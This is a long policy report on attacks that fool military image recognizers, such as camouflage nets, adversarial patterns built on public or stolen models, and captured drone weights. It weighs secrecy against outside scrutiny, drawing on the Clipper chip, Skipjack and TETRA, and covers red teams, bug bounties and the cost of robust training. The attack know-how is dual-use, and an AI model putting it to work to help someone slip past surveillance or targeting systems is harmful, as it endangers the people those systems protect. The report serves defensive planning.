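The table is an invented example of such a report. It compares two recognizers for the same drone, one of which, model B, has had robust training. Each percentage is the share of trucks found in 400 independent passes. The attacker in each row also has everything listed in the rows above it.

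| What the enemy has | Model A | Model B | Analysts' judgment of the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 92 percent | 86 percent | Only careless units |
| Ordinary nets | 76 percent | 70 percent | In use now |
| Patterns designed on public models | 72 percent | 65 percent | Possible within months |
| The contractor's test report | 54 percent | 56 percent | No sign of a leak |
| A captured drone that still runs | 44 percent | 51 percent | Likely soon after the first losses |
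| The weights and all the code | 35 percent | 49 percent | Possible within a year of the first losses |

A test based only on current intelligence would produce only the row for ordinary nets, where model A is 6 points ahead, while a test that only assumed an enemy with full knowledge would produce only the last row, where model B is 14 points ahead. With 400 passes per result, chance could easily produce a 6-point gap between two equally good models, but it is unlikely to produce a 14-point gap.

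The program office can also use the report to decide what to protect. Model A would lose 18 points if the test report leaked. It would lose only another 9 if an enemy that already had a working captured drone also got the weights and code. Protecting the weights on such a drone could therefore save at most 9 points, while better protection for the test report might save twice as much at very little cost.

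If a drone comes down in enemy territory, the analysts revise their judgment of what the enemy knows, and commanders consult a lower row of the table. Nobody has to repeat the flights until the developer changes the model. An enemy may not gain knowledge in the order of the table, but the report still gives upper and lower limits for the share of trucks a model should find. If the enemy has captured a drone but has not seen the test report, model A should find between 44 and 72 percent of the trucks, apart from sampling error.

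Such a test is expensive because six levels, two models and 400 passes for each combination add up to 4,800 independent passes. Cutting to 100 passes per combination would increase the margin of error on each figure from about 5 points to about 10. A program office could save money by running all six levels in simulation and only three outdoors, perhaps ordinary nets, public models and full knowledge. It shouldn't rely on simulation alone, as RAND's desert trial showed.

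The finished report would be valuable to a spy, since it lists what defeats each model and which theft would help most. The operational test office already worries about much less detailed documents. By August 2026 it had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Ukrainian news site Babel, citing Bloomberg, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, made the decision because of a fear that other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in the unclassified reports.

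## Classification and outside scrutiny as ways to find flaws

Classifying a recognizer hides its weaknesses from the enemy, but it also shuts out most of the people who might find them first. If the developer published the design, enemy analysts and friendly researchers could both search it for flaws. Publication would make the recognizer safer only if the friendly side gained more from the search than the enemy did, which depends partly on whether anyone can fix the flaws the researchers find.

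### When disclosure helps security

Computer scientists often say that there is "no security through obscurity", while armed forces teach that "loose lips sink ships". In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to President Clinton, tries to work out when each side is right. He compares a secret defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees that happen will walk around it.

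The value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they can share what they learn. Hackers can probe a popular firewall thousands of times, see immediately whether they got in, and post a successful method online, so hiding the firewall's design achieves little. But intruders can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it, so Swire concludes that secrecy remains useful for surveillance.

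Publication can also improve a defense over time. Swire expects this when a system has many flaws, comes under frequent attack, has to work with other people's systems, and depends on experts outside the organization. In 2004 he reduced the model to two questions, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. They give four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
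|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A recognizer on a surveillance drone resembles the hidden camera. An enemy can drive trucks under it every day and share observations between units, but seldom learns which trucks it detected. A recognizer that controls an air defense gun is more like the pit, since everyone can see when the gun fires. Both fall mainly in the military case because their owner can send a fix to every unit through the chain of command, whereas a company with millions of unknown customers has to announce it publicly.

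Many of the leading specialists in machine learning work at universities and commercial companies, which is a reason for more openness. Swire's assumption that armed forces and their contractors know their own technology best is therefore doubtful for machine learning. Swire also warns that government agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret, because they have no competitors.

Swire doesn't expect secrecy to last against a serious enemy. He writes that in wartime it is prudent to assume the enemy knows any flaw the defender knows about. A program office can plan on that assumption and still keep its list of flaws classified, in case the enemy hasn't found them yet.

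### Anderson's argument that open and closed systems are equal

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, considered how long it takes to find flaws. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts with a program that has many independent bugs. If bug *i* causes failures at an average rate of *E*ᵢ per hour, the chance that it survives *t* hours of random testing is exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers find the most troublesome bugs first, and the failure rate from all the remaining bugs falls to about

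*K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the original quality of the code. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. Attackers then need λ times as long to find a given bug, but if the testers can't see the code either, their *t* hours accomplish only as much as *t*/λ hours with the code. The failure rate is then *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), or *K*/*t*, the same as when both sides can see the code.

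A classified recognizer doesn't fit this result if its own testers have full access. Suppose they work for *t*ᵢ hours. While the design stays secret, an enemy finds flaws at a rate of *K*/(λ*t*ᵢ). If the owner publishes it, outsiders contribute another *t*ₒ hours of testing, but the enemy can now search at full speed, so the rate is *K*/(*t*ᵢ + *t*ₒ). Publication is better for the owner only if

*t*ₒ > (λ − 1)*t*ᵢ

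With λ = 4 and 10,000 hours of internal testing, outsiders would have to put in more than 30,000 hours. A widely used program can easily attract that much attention, but a recognizer for one type of military drone might not.

The owner does worst if it keeps the design secret and the enemy captures a copy anyway. The enemy can then search at full speed for flaws in a design that only the owner's staff has tested. In the example, the enemy would find flaws four times as fast as it would if outsiders had contributed 30,000 hours of testing.

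Anderson presents the equality as a starting point for asking how real systems differ from the ideal. His calculation assumes that people find bugs at random and fix them immediately. Real testers have habits, so a program that seems reliable after long testing by one person may quickly show new bugs when someone else tests it. Testers who want to break a system also tend to do better than evaluators paid by the seller. A few new, hostile testers may therefore find more bugs than others would in the same number of hours.

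The calculation also assumes that bugs are unrelated, but finding one can lead to others. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. A recognizer's weaknesses are similarly related, because someone who can calculate one adversarial patch can use the same method to calculate others.

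### The Clipper chip and its cipher

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave investigators with legal authority a way to listen. With each call, the chip sent an extra 128-bit field containing its 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit encrypted copy of the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to detect tampering. Two agencies held the information needed to decrypt the key, an arrangement called key escrow. NSA kept the cipher, Skipjack, and the details of the field secret.

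Matt Blaze worked at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around the system. He recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that NSA gave him sample cards with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. He couldn't see inside the chip, so he sent it altered fields and noted which ones it accepted. It rejected any valid field after he changed a single bit. But the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user who kept trying random fields would eventually find one that the chip accepted but investigators couldn't use. The user would then have the strong cipher without the wiretap feature.

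Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994 and sent the paper to NSA. The New York Times soon put the story on its front page. In June NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that its researchers had known users could defeat the feature and had accepted the risk. It quoted Blaze's estimate that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search to about three and a half years at the same speed, but the other contents of the field left no room for one.

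The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have sped this up. But he thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware and a database of keys that many people would want to steal.

Skipjack did much better than the escrow field. In June 1993 the government showed the secret cipher to five outside experts. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) followed about five weeks later. They didn't have time to repeat NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year, so they mainly reviewed that work and ran some tests of their own. They assumed an attacker would know the cipher's design, and found no significant risk of a shortcut to the key.

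NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and academic cryptographers immediately began analyzing it. The cipher scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) presented an attack on a 31-round version that was only slightly faster than trying every key and did not extend to the full cipher. They had also found that removing three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits, produced a version that a personal computer could break in seconds. A less skilled team could easily have made a mistake that small.

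Skipjack shows that a design can be sound without public scrutiny if its owner has enough experts trying to break it. Few contractors that build recognizers could match NSA's effort. Even NSA's program had a weakness in its escrow system, which the outside review missed because Brickell and colleagues postponed judging that system while it was still being designed. A program office that invites outsiders to review only the neural network could likewise miss a flaw in the software that crops the images.

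### TETRA radios

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995, used in more than 100 countries. Its users include police, emergency services and some armed forces. The standard is public, but its ciphers were secret. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* reports that ETSI, the European standards body that created TETRA, refused for decades to let independent researchers examine the ciphers.

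Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue recovered the ciphers by reverse engineering and found five vulnerabilities. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* dates the discovery to 2020. The researchers told the Dutch cybersecurity center that December but waited until July 2023 to tell the public, to give radio users time to respond. One of the ciphers, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. Midnight Blue calls this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the term and said export controls had determined the strength of the encryption.

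Some users could protect themselves by adding end-to-end encryption, a separate layer that keeps a message scrambled from one radio to the other. In August 2025 the same researchers reported that a version of this layer had a similar weakness, because it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, they had considered it urgent to check the layer because people regarded it as a remedy for the earlier flaws. By then ETSI had dropped its secrecy policy, announcing in 2023 that it would publish the original ciphers.

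If ETSI's explanation is right, TEA1's designers knew it was weak, just as the Clipper chip's designers knew about the escrow flaw. Secrecy hid the weakness from the police forces that bought the radios, but a foreign intelligence service could have taken a radio apart as the Dutch researchers did. The manufacturers allowed to see the cipher had promised not to talk about it and had a financial interest in selling the radios. A program office can be in the same position as those police forces if a contractor knows when its recognizer fails but treats that information as proprietary.

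These cases are well known because outsiders eventually got access. They don't show what share of secret designs have serious flaws, since outsiders haven't examined most of them.

### Inviting some outsiders in

An owner can also show a system to selected outsiders without publishing it. The US Department of Defense has done this on a large scale for ordinary software, but much less for AI.

| Program | Who took part | What they examined | Published result |
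|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack review, 1993 | 5 experts | A classified cipher | No significant weakness |
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | More than 1,400 registered hackers | Five public websites | 138 valid flaws |
| F-15 test, 2019 | 7 vetted hackers | A device that collects data from the jet's cameras and sensors | Serious flaws, number not published |
| Medical AI pilot, announced in January 2025 | More than 200 clinicians and health analysts | Three language models | More than 800 possible flaws and biases |

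Hack the Pentagon was a bug bounty, a program that pays people for each valid flaw they report. It paid out about $75,000. Since November 2016 the Department of Defense has also let anyone report flaws in its public systems for no reward, and by early 2024 it had received more than 50,000 reports.

The F-15 test came closer to assessing a weapon. The Washington Post reported that the hackers found flaws that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after an earlier test. Independent testers can therefore be useful even when the owner already knows about a problem, because they can check the repair.

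The department's first AI bounty, in early 2024, offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in chatbots. The later medical pilot tested models that summarized doctors' notes or answered medical questions. Neither involved target recognition, and no military bounty on a target recognizer appears to be public.

A red team cleared to see classified material can examine the real weights and test reports. But many machine learning researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who normally can't get a clearance. Eligible researchers may work for the same few contractors and look for the same kinds of flaws.

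An owner could reach far more researchers by publishing an unclassified stand-in, such as a recognizer with the same architecture trained on public satellite images, and offering prizes for patterns that defeat it. But a stand-in similar enough to the real model to reveal its flaws would also give the enemy an excellent surrogate model. A less similar one would be safer to publish but would reveal less. Stand-ins are probably most useful for parts the enemy can already get, such as a public encoder.

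Allies can test the real system with their own cameras and in their own terrain, but each new partner could also leak it. If each of ten partners independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40 percent. TETRA also shows that people given access to a system may not look for flaws or report them. An agreement with an ally could specify how many hours its red team will spend on the system and who will receive the findings.

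Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, recommend red teams and a confidential channel for reporting flaws in machine learning systems. They would build on the emergency teams that began coordinating responses to ordinary software attacks after a computer worm spread across the internet in 1988. They also want those teams to hire new kinds of experts, because someone can fool a recognition system without breaking into a computer.

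### When nobody can repair the flaws

Public scrutiny worked well in cryptography partly because experts could replace a broken cipher with a better one. Image recognizers have no such replacement yet, so more scrutiny might produce a long list of attacks and few repairs.

In an extreme example from Anderson, a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. Testers who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1 percent of the total. Even if they fix all of these, the attacker's average search grows by only about an hour. If they publish the 1,000 bugs before every unit has the repairs, they give the enemy 1,000 working attacks.

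Swire makes a similar exception to his case for openness. Once defenders have fixed everything they can, publishing the remaining flaws helps only the attackers. He thinks it was reasonable, for example, to hide more of a system's design in periods when the best codebreakers could read any cipher then in use. In this respect, today's recognizers are more like those old ciphers than like modern ones.

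Openness doesn't guarantee repairs, even for ordinary software. Hall and colleagues cite Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. But they also point out that a published attack can teach other developers what to avoid.

An owner who knows about a flaw can change how people use the system, which is the best reply to the pessimists. Hall and colleagues argue that a clear statement of what a system can't withstand helps users decide where using it is risky and where they shouldn't use it at all. Waltzman and Szayna likewise believe that developers can't eliminate every weakness in machine learning but can limit the harm, for instance by giving the system's operator a clear view of what it is doing and a way to override it.

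A hypothetical case illustrates the danger of an undiscovered flaw. A tank brigade's vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so the crews shoot at their own side and kill six soldiers. The case is based on a real incident involving tanks without automated vision. A commander who knew about the flaw could, without having the model retrained, order crews not to fire on the basis of a flash alone and to check first where friendly units are.

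The same approach can work against camouflage. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, roof decals stopped working when seen from the side. If a red team found this weakness, the owner could have drones take a second look from the side, though trees and buildings would block more of the view.

These rules have limits. Checking the position of friendly units takes time that a tank crew under fire may not have. If a pattern fools the recognizer from every angle and in any light, the only safe rule may be to have a person look at every image, which removes much of the reason for using one. The rules also protect only against flaws that somebody has found.

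Findings about a system's flaws need to reach the people who operate it. If a red team's report is classified too highly for drone crews to see, the crews will keep trusting the recognizer in conditions where the red team found that it fails. They may need only a short list of those conditions, without the patterns or calculations that an enemy would need to reproduce the attack.

The public doesn't need that list, so the reply supports private testing more strongly than publication. An owner can let researchers publish a general method of attack while withholding which patterns defeat its model. Hall and colleagues describe a similar custom in computer security, where researchers usually report a flaw to the developer first and tell the public after a delay that allows time for a fix. If no fix is available, the delay could reasonably last until the recognizer is no longer in use.

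## Choosing the assumption for a particular system

Before choosing a recognizer, a program office has to estimate how much the enemy is likely to know about the recognizer and decide how much everyday accuracy to give up for protection. The right choice may differ between a drone that will crash in enemy territory and a computer in a guarded building.

### What robust training costs and saves

The break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, *z* = *Ap*, applies only when all errors are equally harmful. Their full cost model gives an ordinary error the cost *c*ₙ and an error caused by an attack the cost *c*ₐ. As before, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* is the accuracy that robust training gives up, and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. The ordinary and robust models are equally good when

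*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* = *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*)

The left side is the harm from the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the harm it prevents on attacked ones. The paper's simplified equation leaves out a *z*, so this version comes from the full equation before it.

If an attacked error costs *r* times as much as an ordinary one, robust training is worthwhile as long as *z* is less than

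*rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

In the earlier example of a 95 percent accurate model with attacks on 1 percent of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points if an error on an attacked input does the same harm as any other error. It rises to 8.7 points if that error does 10 times as much harm, and to about 48 if it does 100 times as much. When attacks are rare, the limit depends almost entirely on *rp*, the relative harm of an error on an attacked input (*r*) multiplied by the share of inputs attacked (*p*). A launcher hidden in one image out of 10,000 therefore justifies about the same sacrifice in accuracy as one hidden in one image out of 100, if missing the rarer launcher does 100 times as much harm.

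The equation favors robust training because it assumes that the ordinary model is wrong on every attacked input and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on unattacked ones. Even the best robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 20 percentage points less accurate under attack.

Raff and colleagues then judge which attacks an average company should worry about. They call evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model or can only query it. For an attacker who knows everything, they set *p* at about zero. They didn't measure this value, but it is enough to rule out robust training against such an attacker, because the training has no net benefit if nobody attacks.

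Their reason is that so much access offers easier ways to do harm. An intruder who could secretly alter a hospital's scans, for example, could more easily alter the patient's record. In war, however, an enemy can have the knowledge without the access. Engineers who copy a recognizer from a crashed drone can study its weights for months, but they can't change anything on the drones still flying. Fooling the cameras may be one of the few ways they can use what they learned.

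The paper makes an exception for models that users can take apart, and its example is Cylance, an antivirus product available to home users. People could extract a list that the product used to recognize harmless files, and malicious files containing text from the list got past it. A drone that carries its own recognizer fits this exception from its first flight over enemy territory. The paper's other exception is for stolen data, and it covers a recognizer on a guarded server only after a theft, which the owner may not notice. Raff and colleagues also name governments as a special risk, because hostile states have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once.

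### Adding the chance of a leak

The cost model has no term for secrecy, but it is easy to add one. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy knows the design and can use it. On average, an attack then destroys a share

*s* = *qs*₁ + (1 − *q*)*s*₀

of the ordinary model's correct answers, where *s*₁ is the share lost to an attacker who knows the design and *s*₀ is the share lost to one who doesn't. Multiplying the earlier limit on *z* by *s* gives the new limit. This extension is not in the paper by Raff and colleagues, and its inputs come from laboratory tests, so the results are only illustrative.

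RAND's experiment gives *s*₁ = 65/73, or 0.89, and *s*₀ = 55/73, or 0.75. Raff and colleagues attribute figures of 1.0 and 0.33 to a study by Richards and colleagues. That study doesn't fully support them, so they are best read as an optimistic view of secrecy. The table shows by how many points robust training may reduce ordinary accuracy if 1 percent of inputs are attacks and an error on an attacked input is 10 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

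| Chance that the enemy knows the design | With RAND's figures | With the figures Raff and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 25 percent | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 50 percent | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 percent | 7.8 | 8.7 |

On RAND's figures, it hardly matters whether the design has leaked. On the other figures, the amount of accuracy worth giving up triples if the design is certain to have leaked. A program office should therefore find out which column its own recognizer resembles before it spends much effort on estimating *q*, which it can only guess at. To find out, it can measure *s*₀ by attacking the recognizer with patterns prepared on other models.

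Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) provide a rough figure for *z* in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. On CIFAR-10, the undefended models they collected averaged 94.0 percent accuracy on ordinary images and the defended ones 87.7 percent, a difference of 6.3 points. On ImageNet the difference was 4.1 points. A loss of 6.3 points would be acceptable at any value of *q* on RAND's figures, but only when *q* is above about 59 percent on the others.

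The share of inputs that are attacks, *p*, is also uncertain. Raff and colleagues suggest carefully checking a random sample of the model's results. If analysts check 300 images and find no attacks, they can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 1 percent. This works only if the analysts can spot attacks that the recognizer missed, and a launcher under a good net may fool them too.

### Training against a less informed attacker

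Robust training usually prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. A developer can instead prepare it for an attacker who has only public models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (*PubDef*, 2023) trained an ImageNet model on attacks computed from three public models, then tested it against every pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The table shows the model's accuracy under the most damaging of these attacks.

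| Model | Ordinary images | Attacker has public models | Attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Usual robust training | 63.0 percent | 36.2 percent | At most 36.2 percent |
| PubDef | 78.6 percent | 63.0 percent | 0 percent |

Preparing for the weaker attacker lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 17 for the stronger one. But PubDef, the defense against the weaker attacker, gives no protection once the weights leak. Sitawarin and colleagues say that it is suitable only where the owner can keep the weights secret, and that a well-financed attacker might get around it by training a private surrogate model. A state could afford to do that. The test also covered only faint changes to digital images.

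A program office could use these figures to choose between the two kinds of training. If 1 percent of inputs are attacks and an error on an attacked input is 10 times as bad as an ordinary one, PubDef is better even if the weights have certainly leaked, because it makes far fewer ordinary errors. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as bad, the usual robust training becomes better once *q* passes about 67 percent. The office therefore needs to know only whether *q* is above or below the threshold.

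A defender can benefit from hiding whether a model has had any robust training. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that attackers did better when their surrogate was of the same kind as the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks prepared on a defended surrogate did 49 points less damage to undefended targets than attacks prepared on an undefended one. The opposite mistake reduced the damage by only about 5 points, so an attacker who has to guess can limit the loss by using an undefended surrogate.

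An owner may also learn something about *q* from the attacks themselves. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a way to infer an attacker's characteristics from observed attacks. The method works only for simple models, such as linear ones, and can identify the attacker only with limited precision. For a neural network, the owner could test a captured camouflage net on several models. If the pattern works much better on the owner's exact model than on similar ones, the enemy probably had the weights.

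### How real attackers choose their methods

Knowing what attackers do when they have a choice helps us estimate how often, and how, an enemy will attack a recognizer. The best evidence comes from ordinary crime. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that examines images of web pages to find phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector.

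The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). The researchers couldn't rule out that some attackers had calculated gradients, but the tricks had little in common with that method. However, the sample could have missed the best attacks, because it excluded pages that the detector was confident were harmless.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. Some reported attacks that altered a model's inputs or training data, but ordinary security problems, such as unauthorized access, seemed to worry them more.

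More sophisticated attacks don't necessarily take many people. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. One person did it in 12 days using 608 queries, while the winning pair used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals were doing. Twelve days of an expert's time may be too much for a criminal with thousands of easier victims, but a state that wants to hide its missile launchers can easily spare them.

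Apruzzese and colleagues recommend weighing an attacker's gain against the cost of the attack, then the likely damage against the cost of a defense. For a military recognizer, this usually means testing nets, mud and decoys first. But unlike a criminal, an enemy can't switch to an easier victim. It has to hide from whatever drones are overhead, so it will probably try more difficult methods once the easy ones fail. Similarly, Raff and colleagues expect that if companies strengthen only their ordinary security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest attack left.

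### Average losses and worst cases

The cost model compares average losses, but many military planners would rather prepare for the worst case. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object to a related assumption in game theory, that each side knows the other's aims and costs. They want defenders to describe their uncertainty about these with probabilities, because enemies hide them. They consider perfect knowledge of a system almost never realistic, except perhaps for insiders, but think assuming it can be useful when the defender has to commit first and the attacker has time to watch and learn. Those conditions apply to a weapon that stays in service for years.

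Average losses are a sensible guide when a system makes many decisions, each failure does limited harm, and the owner can fix problems along the way, but a poor guide when a single leak can affect every unit at once. If ten fleets use unrelated models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of leaking, all ten will almost never leak together. If the fleets share one model with the same chance of leaking, there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy can exploit all of them, even though the average loss is the same.

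An enemy can also choose when to use what it knows. It may find a pattern that hides its vehicles and save it for an offensive. Until then, the owner would have months of records with no attacks, and its estimate of *p* would stay close to zero. Worst-case planning makes sense when such a surprise could decide a battle or sink a ship before anyone could respond.

No existing recognizer can withstand every attack, so an owner planning for the worst case can assume that the recognizer will fail completely and ask whether the rest of the force could still do its job. If another sensor or a person would catch the error in time, the owner can choose the recognizer by its average performance.

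### Four systems compared

*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists questions about how feasible an attack is, such as how easily an attacker could obtain samples of the training data, see the system's performance figures or place an object in front of a sensor. The table applies a similar approach to four kinds of military system. The entries are judgments about typical cases, and a particular program could differ.

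| System | How its design could leak | What the enemy can observe | Time to repair | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable attack drone | Crashes, soon after first use | Which vehicles the drones hit | Days to weeks | A missed truck, or a strike on the wrong target |
| Ship's air defense | Spies, contractors and foreign buyers, rarely capture | When the ship fires, and at what | Weeks, and impossible during an attack | Possibly the ship and its crew |
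| Satellite image analysis in a guarded facility | Spies and network intrusions | Very little | Days to weeks, at one site | A launcher that goes unnoticed, perhaps only for a while |
| Surveillance network built on commercial parts | Anyone can buy most of it | Whether guards respond | As long as the supplier takes, plus the time to update every camera | Usually one intrusion |

The developer of an expendable drone should assume that the enemy will know everything on board soon after the first losses. If each lost drone has a 2 percent chance of giving the enemy a usable copy of the model, the chance that the enemy has one, *q*, passes 50 percent after 35 losses and reaches 87 percent after 100. An army that loses drones by the thousand can rely on secrecy only if it replaces each model before the enemy can exploit it, and the new model doesn't share the old one's weaknesses.

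Even so, the developer shouldn't accept every trade-off that makes the drone more robust. If one drone misses a truck, another may find it, so average losses are a reasonable guide. But the developer should count wrong targets separately from missed ones, because attacking a bus is far worse than overlooking a truck. If robust training makes the drone confuse buses with trucks more often, the training may not be worthwhile even if it helps the drone find more hidden trucks.

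A ship's air defense needs worst-case planning, even though its design is less likely to leak. If its software misses 2 percent of incoming missiles, and each miss is independent of the others, there is an 18 percent chance that it will miss at least one in a raid of ten. But if the enemy has found a flight path that the software doesn't detect, all ten missiles may get past it, and the crew will have no time to retrain it. The program office should test the software against an attacker with full knowledge. It should also give the ship a backup that doesn't depend on that software, such as a simple rule that alerts the crew to any fast object heading toward the ship.

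But a ship that fires too quickly is also dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In peacetime, attacks on the model are rare, and an ordinary error can kill as many people as one caused by an attack. Under the cost model, a robust model that misidentifies more airliners is therefore hard to justify in peacetime. The navy could use different settings in peace and war, or require the crew to confirm a target whenever there is time.

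For a model that analyzes satellite images inside a guarded facility, the program office can reasonably plan for a partial-knowledge attacker who has public models and good camouflage, but not the model's weights. The enemy also rarely learns whether analysts noticed a launcher. Training like PubDef's would suit this system because the weights never leave the building. Much of the remaining budget should go to computer security, which the National Academies call the first line of defense.

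The facility also keeps its images. If its staff discover a new kind of camouflage, they can retrain the recognizer and rerun it on last month's pictures, which may show where the launchers were and how they usually move. But a late discovery helps little if the facility's job is to warn of an imminent missile launch. The office should then plan for the worst case, as it would for the ship.

The buyer of a surveillance network built from commercial parts should assume from the first day that the enemy has a working copy. An enemy can install the same camera and software at home and practice walking past them until it finds a way to avoid detection. It may not know the alarm threshold or what other sensors the buyer has added, but it can partly work these out by sending someone toward the fence and seeing whether guards come.

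This buyer often can't use robust training, because the supplier controls the model. The buyer can still have a red team practice on a spare camera, starting with darkness, bad weather and simple disguises. If the team gets through, the most useful purchase may be a different kind of sensor, such as one that detects vibrations in the fence, because a disguise that fools the camera won't stop the fence from shaking when someone climbs it.
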